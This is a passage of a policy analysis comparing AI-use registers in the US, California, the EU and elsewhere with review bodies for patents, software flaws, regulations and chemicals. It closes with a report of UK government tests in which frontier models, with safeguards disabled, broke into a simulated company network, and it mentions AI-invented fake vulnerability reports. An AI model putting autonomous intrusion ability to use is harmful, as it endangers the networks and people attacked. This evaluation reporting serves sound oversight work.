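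NASA comes closest to an example of dilution. By its own account, it had assessed hundreds of uses that did not require assessment, but it had not finished the independent review of its single high-impact use. That is what one would expect if low-risk work had crowded out high-risk work. The evidence would be stronger if the same people did both jobs, which NASA did not say, and if a lack of staff had delayed the review rather than, say, a lack of test data.

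Agencies with short lists did not always label their systems well either. Small agencies (fewer than 1,000 employees) averaged five entries each in 2025, so time spent on the inventory is unlikely to explain any failure to examine their systems. No published comparison shows whether their safeguards are better. Among other agencies with short lists, the National Credit Union Administration labelled five of its six entries high-impact, while the Small Business Administration labelled none and left out a fraud-detection pilot that its inspector general considered high-impact.

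The comparison cannot show why some agencies comply better than others, because agencies differ in what they do, how many reviewers they have and how early they started. Veterans Affairs had labelled many uses by 2024 and NASA none, so Veterans Affairs had more practice with the safeguards. Homeland Security lost weeks to the shutdown. The number of reviewers matters most for whether broad registration dilutes scrutiny, but agencies do not publish it.

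Agencies also report on their own work, so a complete form may reflect thorough reviews or only good record-keeping. Veterans Affairs filled in every field, although its inspector general warned about generative AI in its health service.

The label also distorts the comparison because it determines which systems count. If an agency has ten deployed high-impact uses and removes the label from the five with unfinished safeguards, its compliance rate rises from 50% to 100% without any new testing. An agency that applies the label broadly, as Veterans Affairs does, takes on more work and has more chances to fall short. To compare compliance rates fairly, an independent reviewer would first have to label a sample of each agency's entries.

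### What outsiders found in the full list

Researchers and journalists found most of the doubtful labels because agencies had to publish the uses they considered low-risk. The systems that Brookings found had been downgraded stayed on the list after they lost their labels. If the register had covered only high-impact uses, they would have disappeared from it, and readers could not have told whether they had been downgraded or retired. FedScoop could compare the 2024 and 2025 descriptions of the children's-safety tool only because the department still had to list it.

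The total number of entries was also useful, because a count of two high-impact uses would be unremarkable at a small agency but looks low at a health department with 447 entries.

A shorter register, limited to uses marked high-impact or presumed high-impact, would still include ELITE and the tools for separated families and children's safety. It would leave out the scholarship tool and the second listing of PATTERN, because officials had marked both as simply not high-impact. Outsiders learned little from the entries for email sorters and meeting schedulers. But the people deciding which entries are too mundane to publish can make the same mistakes as those assigning the labels, and nobody outside the agency could check their decisions.

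Even the full list includes only what agencies choose or remember to enter. Lawfare cites records released through a lawsuit that show ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory contained 23. EconoTimes reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but kept off the public list without formal justification.

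Finding a doubtful label leads to scrutiny only if an official acts on it. Homeland Security raised only one label in its July update, and it did not explain that change.

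## What did other review bodies do when filings outgrew their staff?

An overloaded review office can spend less time on each filing, or it can examine some filings closely and leave the rest. Shorter reviews measurably weaken scrutiny, since US patent examiners grant more patents when they get fewer hours per application. Staff at the national vulnerability database, the White House office that reviews regulations and the federal chemicals programme examine only some entries closely. Their experience suggests that a long list does little harm when entries take little work to record and someone other than the filer can change an entry's priority. But setting priorities helps little if an office can't finish even its top-priority cases.

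### Less time per patent

A US patent examiner must presume that an application meets the legal requirements unless they find a reason to reject it. Finding one usually means searching through earlier inventions, so an examiner who runs out of time is likely to grant the patent, even if a longer search would have turned up grounds for refusal.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, using the fact that patent examiners get fewer hours per application as they move up the pay scale. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10–15%, so examiners in the top grade get about half as long as those in the bottom one. They compared each examiner's decisions across a series of promotions, which removes fixed differences between examiners, such as some being more lenient than others.

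After promotions, patent examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports that, in data covering 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7. The researchers also estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman put the average at 19 hours per application, so doubling it would mean 38 hours. This estimate of the effect of doubling is less certain than the main finding, because junior examiners would get far more time than they have now.

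Promoted examiners are more experienced, which could instead explain why they grant more patents. Written Description (2014), a law blog whose author discussed the study at a conference, notes that earlier work by Lemley and Sampat found that grant rates rise with experience. But experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops at each promotion, so a jump in grants at that point suggests that time matters. A promotion might also bring more independence, and that effect would be harder to separate from the loss of time. The researchers assumed that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average, and inferred from this that the extra patents were invalid.

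The cuts in this study are similar in size to those in the worked example, where an AI register doubles in length. Reviews in that example became about 10% shorter with perfect screeners, similar to the cut from one promotion, and 32% shorter with imperfect screeners, about the cut from three promotions. If AI reviewers respond as patent examiners do, they would let through more systems with weaknesses that they could have found.

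AI reviewers face a similar default, since a use normally goes ahead unless somebody objects. But the patent office's cuts in review time came from promotions, not a flood of applications. An office facing a flood might respond differently, for example by hiring more staff or letting a queue build up. The study measures the harm done by shorter reviews but provides little evidence of how often longer lists cause them.

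### How the vulnerability database fell behind

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. Researchers and vendors report flaws to a separate programme that gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. NIST's system copies each new record automatically within about an hour. Contract analysts then add a severity score out of ten, the type of weakness, references and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security teams use this information to find the flaw on their machines and decide how soon to fix it.

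Listing a flaw takes almost no staff time, but analysing it takes a lot. Filings rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but they still had a backlog.

That backlog began in February 2024, when NIST's contract for the analysts lapsed and the work almost stopped. The analysts had generally kept up until then, so the surge in filings did not start it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that managers had known since July 2022 that the contractor couldn't take part in the renewal. They signed a new contract only in May 2024, and the new team was not fully trained until November. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had supplied about half of the database's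 funding, had also stopped contributing.

NIST had promised to clear the backlog by September 2024. Instead, the backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. The table compares the team's output with what it needed.

| | Flaws per month |
|---|---|
| Average analysed in 2025 | about 3,500 |
| Most analysed in any month, June 2024 to December 2025 | no more than 5,000 |
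| Inspector general's estimate for a fully trained team doing nothing else | about 5,300 |
| Needed to clear the backlog by September 2024 | about 6,200 |
| Average new filings, January to mid-November 2026 | over 9,000 |

Better management might have let NIST keep up with filings until the end of 2025. A team analysing 5,300 flaws a month could handle about 63,600 a year, and the inspector general did not expect annual filings to pass 60,000 until 2026. But NIST also had its analysts answer emails, work on another programme and score flaws that others had already scored. NIST and CISA duplicated each other's analysis at least 21,000 times, using the same contractor.

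NIST agreed with the recommendations but called the evaluation unfair. It said its laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million and the contract had lapsed just as AI was increasing the number of reported flaws. The AI explanation is much stronger for 2026, when filings passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). That was far more than the team could have handled even at full staff.

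In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change, so exploited flaws became a smaller share of the total.

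That should make dilution more likely, but the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. They had large security teams and a powerful new tool, while NIST had fewer staff and did not yet have comparable automation. Mosk's results cover the firms' own products, so they do not show how well anyone else coped with the extra reports.

### Ten urgent flaws a month

NIST's delays with the most urgent flaws are more worrying than its total backlog. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and civilian federal agencies must fix these within two weeks. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that NIST had not yet analysed when they entered the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025. For 34% of them, NIST took longer than one weekday, the inspector general's standard for a timely analysis.

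That averages only about ten urgent flaws a month, for a team that could process thousands. Some delays were unavoidable in the months without trained analysts. But although NIST's procedure identified which flaws to analyse first, it set no deadline for them. NIST could easily have added one, however long the list was.

Other exploited flaws waited longer. In May 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reported that, according to the security research firm VulnCheck, NIST had not analysed 11,885 of the 12,720 flaws added since mid-February. More than half of the flaws in VulnCheck's own catalogue of known exploited flaws, which listed twice as many flaws as CISA's, also lacked NIST's analysis.

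### Listing everything, analysing some

In April 2026 NIST gave up on analysing every flaw. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Since April 15 NIST still lists every flaw, but its analysts give priority to three classes, set out in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*:

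- flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers, and tools for managing logins, networks and backups

NIST now aims to analyze the catalogued flaws within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It marks all other flaws "Not Scheduled", including the backlog from before March 2026. It has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already have a score. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular flaw, which it will do "as resources allow."

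NIST did not use severity scores to set priorities, and there are good reasons not to. When different specialists from the inspector general's office scored the same 69 flaws, two per flaw, their detailed ratings matched for only eight. NIST objected that its own analysts have months of training and double-check their scores. Even consistent scores would only weakly predict which flaws attackers will use. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, found evidence of real attacks for only 626 of the 54,012 flaws scored 9 or higher, or 1.2%. Of 1,733 flaws with confirmed attacks, 188 scored below 7, so a common rule of fixing only flaws scored 7 or more would have missed them. The analysis can't count attacks that never become public, and Heaton, a consultant, has corrected it once.

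Evidence of an attack is a more precise test, but it exists only after someone has been harmed. The result also depends on who keeps the records. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) counted 1,766 entries in CISA's catalogue in November 2026, out of 418,263 flaws in total, while another catalogue held 3,302 records of exploitation. NIST can apply the software classes before any attack, so they partly make up for the delay.

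The new rules are too recent for there to be good evidence of what they miss. NIST concedes that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE." Outsiders have trouble checking for gaps, partly because NIST has not published an exact list of the products it will cover.

They also struggle to follow the totals. The number of unscheduled flaws fell from 123,755 on April 15 to 46,788 on May 7, probably because NIST was moving flaws it had deferred in 2025 to a category called "Modified After Enrichment", in batches, as it had announced. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (2026), on jericho.blog, left that category out of its comparison and complained that nearly 77,000 flaws had disappeared without explanation. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counted 94,568 deferred flaws in February. Adding a backlog of about 27,000 gives roughly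 122,000, close to the April 15 figure.

A more serious problem is that false entries can get through. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that 54 of 55 flaws from one source reached the database even though AI had invented them. One had the maximum severity score. If nobody checks most entries, users have to check them themselves. In August NIST asked the public how it should use AI and automation to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

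Entries in AI registers are harder to sort than the flaws in this database. Security researchers can often test a flaw and observe whether attackers use it, but an entry in the US AI inventory describes a purpose, and the harm from a bad decision may never come to light. The inventory is less than 1% as long as the database, though, so a person could read all of it. NIST's analysts can't make a vendor fix anything, so their work helps others set priorities but isn't scrutiny.

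### White House reviewers who can change the label

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of OMB, reviews draft regulations and can send them back to agencies. In the 1980s it reviewed rules of all sizes. GAO counted 19,984 draft rules between January 1981 and May 1989, or about 2,400 a year. The office accepted 77% of them unchanged and another 16.4% after changes.

In September 1993, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 limited review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs to "significant" rules. These include rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or that raise new legal or policy questions. Agencies send the office lists of planned rules and say which they consider significant, and the office can disagree.

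| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Rules reviewed per year | about 2,400 (1981–89) | 500–700 since 1994; 449 in 2025 |
| Rules under review on one day | 254 (July 1, 1993) | 68 (March 31, 1994) |
| Average length of review | shorter than now (1991–93) | 51 days (1994–2011), then rising |

The early results were good. In its first six months under the order, the office reviewed 578 rules, about half the usual number, according to OMB's *Report on Executive Order No. 12866, Regulatory Planning and Review* (1994). Only three reviews went past the 90-day limit, each at the agency's request. The number of rules under review fell by nearly three-quarters, more than the fall in filings would explain, so the office was probably also working faster. But that drop is based on counts from only two days, the first of them early in a new administration.

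The number of reviews later fell further. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* gives 500 to 700 significant rules a year since 1994, and *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) gives 449 rules for 2025, 98 of them economically significant.

A shorter list did not keep reviews quick. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* found that reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011 and then became considerably longer. Crews, who writes for a group that campaigns against regulation, says a typical review takes about two and a half months and notes that reviews were shorter in 1991–93 despite many more rules.

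Longer reviews could mean closer scrutiny of the rules that remained, but removing easy cases also raises the average, even if nobody spends more time on the hard ones. Suppose three-quarters of rules are easy and take 20 days each, while the rest take 60. If the office stops reviewing the easy rules, the average rises from 30 days to 60, although the hard rules get the same review as before. Review time can also include weeks of waiting for a political decision. GAO found in 2003 that the office sometimes reviewed drafts informally before agencies submitted them, so the official dates leave out some of the work.

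The labels provide more useful evidence. By March 1994 agencies had sent in lists of 1,624 planned rules:

- For 1,047, the agency and the office agreed that the rule was not significant.
- For 316, they agreed that it was.
- For the other 261, the office marked the rule significant when the agency had not.

OMB presented this as agreement on 83% of the rules. But of the 577 rules that ended up significant, agencies had failed to label 261 (45%) as significant. Those rules would have skipped review if the agencies' labels had been final.

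Some agencies may have been avoiding the label. OMB acknowledged that people who write rules "might prefer not to have another review layer." It also observed that reviewers tend to want to see more rules, so some of the 261 may not have needed review. In other cases the agency hadn't provided enough information, and disagreements became less common as agencies gained experience. The figures therefore don't measure how often agencies avoided the label, but they show that filers and reviewers can read the same label very differently, as agencies now do with "principal basis" in OMB's AI memo.

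Regulations are easier to sort than AI systems, because the draft text shows what a rule would require and agencies can estimate its cost. The office also sees rules before they take effect, while many AI systems are already running when they enter the inventory. The office reviews rules for cost, legality and the president's priorities as well as for harm. Still, its few hundred serious cases a year are close in number to the 445 high-impact uses in the AI inventory, though the technical difficulty may differ.

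### A long list of chemicals and few evaluations

The US chemicals inventory lists 86,862 substances, of which 42,578 are in active use, according to the consultancy CIRS Group. The Environmental Protection Agency can't evaluate them all, so Congress told it in 2016 to sort them by priority.

EPA must label a substance high-priority if it may present an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. It can label a substance low-priority only if it has enough information to show that the substance doesn't meet that test. If EPA still lacks that information after extra time to gather it, the substance becomes high-priority by default. A company therefore can't keep its chemical out of evaluation by leaving EPA without data. Under the US safeguards for AI, however, an agency can exclude a use by deciding for itself that the label doesn't apply.

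When the EPA labels a chemical high-priority, it starts a risk evaluation that should take three years. But the label "is not a finding of unreasonable risk," according to Safety+Health's *EPA releases final draft scope documents*, which covers 20 such chemicals. A low-priority label means that no evaluation is needed for now.

EPA has made slow progress. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 38 chemicals in evaluation or the rulemaking that follows, less than 0.1% of those in active use, and says EPA is behind its legal deadlines. Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* forecast final evaluations for two chlorinated solvents, and possibly other substances, along with nine proposed evaluations. If EPA completed 20 evaluations every three years, it would need about 6,400 years to evaluate every chemical in active use. Nobody expects it to evaluate them all, since many would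 be low-priority, but at that pace a hazardous chemical could wait decades if EPA did not pick it early.

Deleting all 44,284 inactive substances from its inventory would not help EPA finish any evaluation sooner, because nobody is evaluating them. Missing data is a more likely cause of delay. EPA labelled five more chemicals high-priority in late 2024, but Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency had ordered no new tests of any chemical since October 2024. EPA will probably wait for companies to submit existing studies of the five before ordering tests, and it has extended the companies' deadline to 2027. EPA publishes each evaluation's start date and status in *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*, so outsiders can see which ones are late.

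EPA's reviews of new chemicals show that an agency can also fall behind when it receives few filings. Companies must notify EPA before they make a new chemical. In fiscal 2025 it received 154 of these notices and completed 135, including 21 that companies withdrew or EPA declared invalid, according to Bergeson & Campbell. In the first half of the year, EPA had put a lot of effort into overdue exemption requests for chemicals made in small volumes. The firm doesn't say whether the same staff handled both, but if they did, this may be a small example of lower-stakes filings delaying more important ones.

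Chemical review is a poor model for the speed of AI review. A substance's properties don't change during a three-year evaluation, but a vendor may replace an AI model several times in that period. A chemical on the inventory can also be used in many factories and products, so EPA can cover many uses with one evaluation. US agencies assess AI one use at a time, even when several uses rely on the same model.

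### Which rules kept attention on serious cases?

The four bodies differ in what they examine closely, and in who can correct a mistake in the sorting.

| Body | What gets close examination | What happens to the rest | Who can raise an entry's priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability database | Exploited flaws, and flaws in federal or critical software | NIST lists them without its own analysis | NIST, including at a user's request |
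| White House review | Significant rules | Agencies issue them without this review | The White House office |
| Chemicals programme | High-priority substances | They stay on the inventory | EPA |
| Patent office | Every application | Nothing is left over | Nobody needs to |

The best-supported approach is to let a reviewer outside the filing agency change the label. The White House office relabeled 261 rules as significant, and it could find them only because agencies also had to list the rules they considered insignificant. Each agency controls its own AI labels, and OMB has no similar routine power to change them.

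Deadlines for the most serious cases also seem to help. The White House office met its 90-day limit in almost every case in its first six months, while NIST identified which flaws were urgent but set no deadline, and was late with a third of them. But EPA still misses its legal deadlines, so a deadline can't make up for missing data or too few reviewers.

NIST offers to analyse any flaw on request, which takes little work and helps protect against errors in its sorting. Hospitals or power companies may know that an obscure product is very important to them, even if it is in none of the priority classes. They can only ask about flaws they can see, so the offer also depends on keeping the full list public. It is too early to say whether it works, because NIST reviews these requests only when it has time.

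Keeping the long list has to take little staff time, though. A computer copies new flaws into NIST's vulnerability database, and EPA's risk evaluators can ignore thousands of substances on the chemicals inventory. But agencies compile the AI inventory largely by hand. Where the same people also oversee AI systems, as at the IRS, every mundane entry takes some time from their other work.

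## Do narrower registers work better?

A register limited to risky systems would spare agencies from listing email sorters and meeting schedulers. But no published evidence shows that reviewers have used the time saved to examine risky systems more closely. California tried such a register, and in the first year its agencies declared no systems, although two of them had well-known ones that seemed to qualify. In 2026 the European Union considered dropping a class of entries from its planned database, then decided to keep them with less detail.

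### California's empty list

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems." A system qualifies if it assists or replaces officials in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. It must also produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and databases, which keeps most everyday tools out of the inventory.

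As written, this test is easier to meet than OMB's because a tool only has to "assist" a decision, while the US high-impact label requires the tool's output to be a principal basis for one.

In 2024, the California Department of Technology asked 204 agencies to report their high-risk systems and sent weekly reminders until 198 had replied. No agency reported using one, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

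CalMatters (2025), a state-government news site, doubted this. The corrections department gives most people in prison a score for their risk of reoffending, and one of its tools, COMPAS, has faced accusations of racial bias for years. The employment department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters during the 2020 Christmas holidays, when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The employment department said its fraud detection was confidential when asked whether it still used the software.

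Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which would make little sense if the state had none. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. He also told CalMatters that his department did not know how agencies used the software they bought: "I only know what they report back up to us."

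The department had followed up on missing replies but described no check on whether the replies were accurate, so the 97% response rate showed very little about what the agencies were using.

### Eight systems in the second year

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists eight systems from four agencies.

| System | Agency | What it helps decide | Status |
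|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Rehabilitation plans | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Places on education and re-entry programmes, and parole supervision | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Penalties for parole violations, and whether to end parole | In use |
| Proctorio | State University | Whether a student cheated in an exam | In use |
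| Turnitin AI writing detector | State University | Whether a student used AI to write an assignment | In use |
| UI Fraud Detect | Employment | Whether to ask an unemployment claimant for more evidence | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
| Customised GPT | State University | Which job applicants meet the minimum qualifications | Discontinued |

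The critics were right about both of their main examples. The definition of a high-risk system had not changed between the two surveys, and the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The second survey went to 182 agencies, fewer than the first, mainly because the State University answered once instead of campus by campus.

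KPBS attributes the longer list to closer questioning by the technology department. That may be part of the explanation, but the procedure in the inventory applied only to agencies that had declared a system. Staff checked that those submissions were complete, then met the agencies to ask four things:

- whether the automated features were switched on
- whether the system materially affected real people
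- which area of life it affected
- whether officials acted on a simple output immediately or used a more complex one in a longer review

The last question resembles the principal-basis test, and it sits awkwardly with a law that covers tools that merely assist.

After this questioning, six agencies withdrew seven systems, nearly half of the 15 that agencies had declared at one time or another. Most of the withdrawals look correct. For instance, the transport department removed two tools for general traffic research, and the California Science Center removed a security system whose automated features were disabled. The Department of Rehabilitation's tool for "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge from its name, but the department stated that it only compiled data, and the law excludes such tools. The inventory includes these reasons, so outsiders can at least consider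 them.

The other 165 agencies that replied all declared no high-risk systems. The inventory gives no such reasons for their answers, and the technology department described no interviews with them. The department therefore checked for systems wrongly reported as high-risk but not for high-risk systems that agencies had failed to report, although the first year's failure had consisted entirely of unreported systems.

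A short list did leave room for detail. Most entries run to a page or more, and some include facts that would help a reviewer decide where to look. The corrections department writes that people with the highest static risk score, 5, cannot join its community re-entry programmes. It also cannot change an automated score, so anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The State University acknowledges that outside studies of Turnitin's detector found false accusations, especially against non-native English speakers.

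But the agencies wrote these descriptions themselves, and none gives an error rate. The cannabis department reports only that its tool and its inspectors reached "very comparable results" on hundreds of images. The technology department offers guidance, but each agency decides for itself what counts as high-risk. The department's interviews fall short of scrutiny because they tested only whether a system belonged on the list, not whether it worked.

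KPBS also noted omissions, including Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the State University's ChatGPT contract. A high-risk register is supposed to leave out general assistants, but this means readers cannot see which departments have one, and so cannot ask whether staff use it for anything more serious than drafting. Officials keep a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to give it to CalMatters, citing security.

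### The EU's exempt systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also aims its database at high-risk systems, but it handles doubtful cases differently. Annex III lists sensitive areas, such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and border control. A company that sells an AI system for use in one of these areas must normally treat it as high-risk and register it before sale. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

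Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the developer, exempt a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result properly
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

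A system that profiles individuals can never qualify. The provider decides whether any other system does, and much depends on how it describes the product. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, tie a system's "intended purpose" to the provider's own instructions and sales materials.

Under the original Act, a provider that claimed the exemption still had to write down its assessment and register the system. EU regulators could therefore see a list of companies that had decided the rules did not apply to them, but California has no equivalent.

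In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this second registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. According to a Council of the EU summary, the aim was to ease the burden on providers whose systems do only narrow or procedural tasks. The Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to national officials, called the change proportionate because strong safeguards would remain. Providers would still have to document their assessments. The Commission added that companies would no longer risk punishment for failing to register exempt systems. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* welcomed relief for "a vast number of businesses" from a disproportionate burden.

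Opponents thought companies would abuse the exemption if nobody could see them using it. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, supported cutting red tape in general but wanted to keep the duty to register. They warned that deleting it would give providers "an undesirable incentive" to claim the exemption when they should not. *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, announced a joint letter from 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals. It argued that the change would move the Act towards self-regulation and make risky systems harder for regulators to find.

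EDRi also put the saving at about €100 per company, a figure it attributed to the Commission's estimates. If that is right, 10,000 companies would save €1 million in total, so the burden argument looks weak. It also depends on exempt systems being low-risk, which the entries would help others check.

The argument about evasion also has limits. A dishonest provider could claim that its product falls outside the sensitive areas, and would then have nothing to register under either version of the law. Registration also deters false claims only if someone reads the entries and asks for the evidence. But the Act, unlike OMB's memo, allows authorities to fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, and a list of exemption claims would give them a starting point for finding such providers.

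The Commission's January argument was about companies' costs and legal risks. Neither side argued about whether registering exempt systems would keep regulators from examining dangerous ones.

### What the final law kept

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the negotiations, reports that Parliament and the member states both restored the registration duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability." It also removes two fields from the entry, the provider's brief summary of why the system is exempt and the list of countries where it is available.

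The entry will still show which of the four conditions the provider relies on. A regulator might read that a recruitment tool only performs a preparatory task, but would have to request the full assessment to learn why. Removing the summary saves the provider little work, since it must write that assessment anyway, and regulators lose the field that would have helped them most in deciding which claims to question first.

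It will be some time before anyone knows how well the arrangement works, because the rules that classify systems in the sensitive areas as high-risk apply only from December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their designs change significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

The US inventory gives a rough idea of how much shorter an EU-style list could be. A register limited to the uses that agencies marked high-impact or presumed high-impact would have 555 entries, 85% fewer than the full inventory.

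### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the standard's website held only 33 records that January. In an autumn 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, 37% of the 87 government bodies that replied had deployed AI. Some of their tools would have been out of scope, so the two figures do not show how many records were missing, but 33 is very few for a whole central government.

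The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that 70 central government organisations had 433 AI systems between them, and that only 5% of these, about 22, were in the national algorithm register. Yet the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems. Registration was not legally required at the time, so the register was short because organisations neglected it, not because it was designed to be narrow. The case is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a light registration workload leads to more risk assessment.

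Canada chose to register AI systems broadly. Its first federal register, published in November 2025, listed more than 400. A separate, older directive requires departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems and sets stricter duties for those that could do more harm. A department can therefore list a routine tool without having to put it through the review meant for a benefits system.

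### The price of each design

A broad register takes more time to fill in. Suppose each of the 3,166 US entries not marked high-impact takes an hour (an invented figure) to complete. Spread evenly over 41 agencies, that would be 77 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time every year. But the entries are not spread evenly, and Health and Human Services has 445 of them, which would take one person 11 weeks. The loss is serious if that person would otherwise be testing high-risk systems.

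A narrow register avoids most of this form-filling, but agencies still have to decide which systems belong on it. California's departments had to check their systems against the definition, and 175 agencies sent in surveys to produce a list of eight. That judgement takes about as much effort under a broad register, but a broad register lets people outside the agency see the result.

Visibility matters because it makes errors easier to find. In the earlier worked example, screeners missed about 45 high-risk systems among roughly 3,050 unflagged entries. An auditor could pick 200 of those entries at random, spend 15 minutes on each, and expect to find about three of the missed systems in 50 hours. That assumes the entries are honest and clear enough for the auditor to recognise a risky system. With a narrow register, the auditor would have no list to sample from and would have to search contracts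 and interview officials, as GAO did to find the IRS's missing tools.

A narrow register also gives agencies a stronger reason to leave systems off it. An agency that adds a system to a high-risk register admits that the system could seriously harm people. On a broad register, it can disclose the system and still dispute the high-risk label. Some would argue that this makes disclosure too easy on agencies. The US downgrades partly support that view, though the downgraded systems stayed in public view.

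A short register has the advantage of being easier to read. A journalist can describe all of California's systems in one article, and a legislator's staff can read the whole inventory before a hearing. Few people will read a broad register of 3,611 rows, although they can filter it by its labels.

### Did reviewers gain any time?

No figures from these registers show that reviewers spent longer on risky systems because they had fewer entries to handle. California comes closest, because its technology department met the agencies that had declared high-risk systems, which it could hardly have done for thousands of entries. But the register was just as narrow in its first year, when the department accepted every answer and reported that there was nothing to list. The department could also have kept a long list and met agencies only about the riskiest systems on it.

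## How could reviewers pick out systems with dangerous capabilities?

To find dangerous capabilities, reviewers would need to know which model each system uses and what the system has permission to do, but the US inventory records neither. Its high-impact label depends on how a use affects people, so an agency could correctly leave the label off a tool that only writes spreadsheet formulas, even if the tool's model can break into networks unaided.

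Group reporting makes dangerous capabilities harder to spot, because it covers code generation and security controls, the two office tasks closest to hacking, but doesn't record which model a product runs on. Individual entries are only slightly more useful. OMB asks for the vendor and the name of any authorised system, but not for the model's version, permissions, network access or number of users. GovExec found 25 entries that mention Anthropic's Claude, a name that covers models of very different ability.

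The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and, separately, general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

### What the strongest models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results on December 1, 2026 that show why the model matters. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

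The test conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show the models' capabilities, but an ordinary customer might not be able to get them to do the same things.

For a register, the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is the most important finding. If a software update moved an agency's coding assistant from Sol to a successor, the vendor, purpose and outputs in its inventory entry would all stay the same. The agency could also gain the new ability without seeking it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

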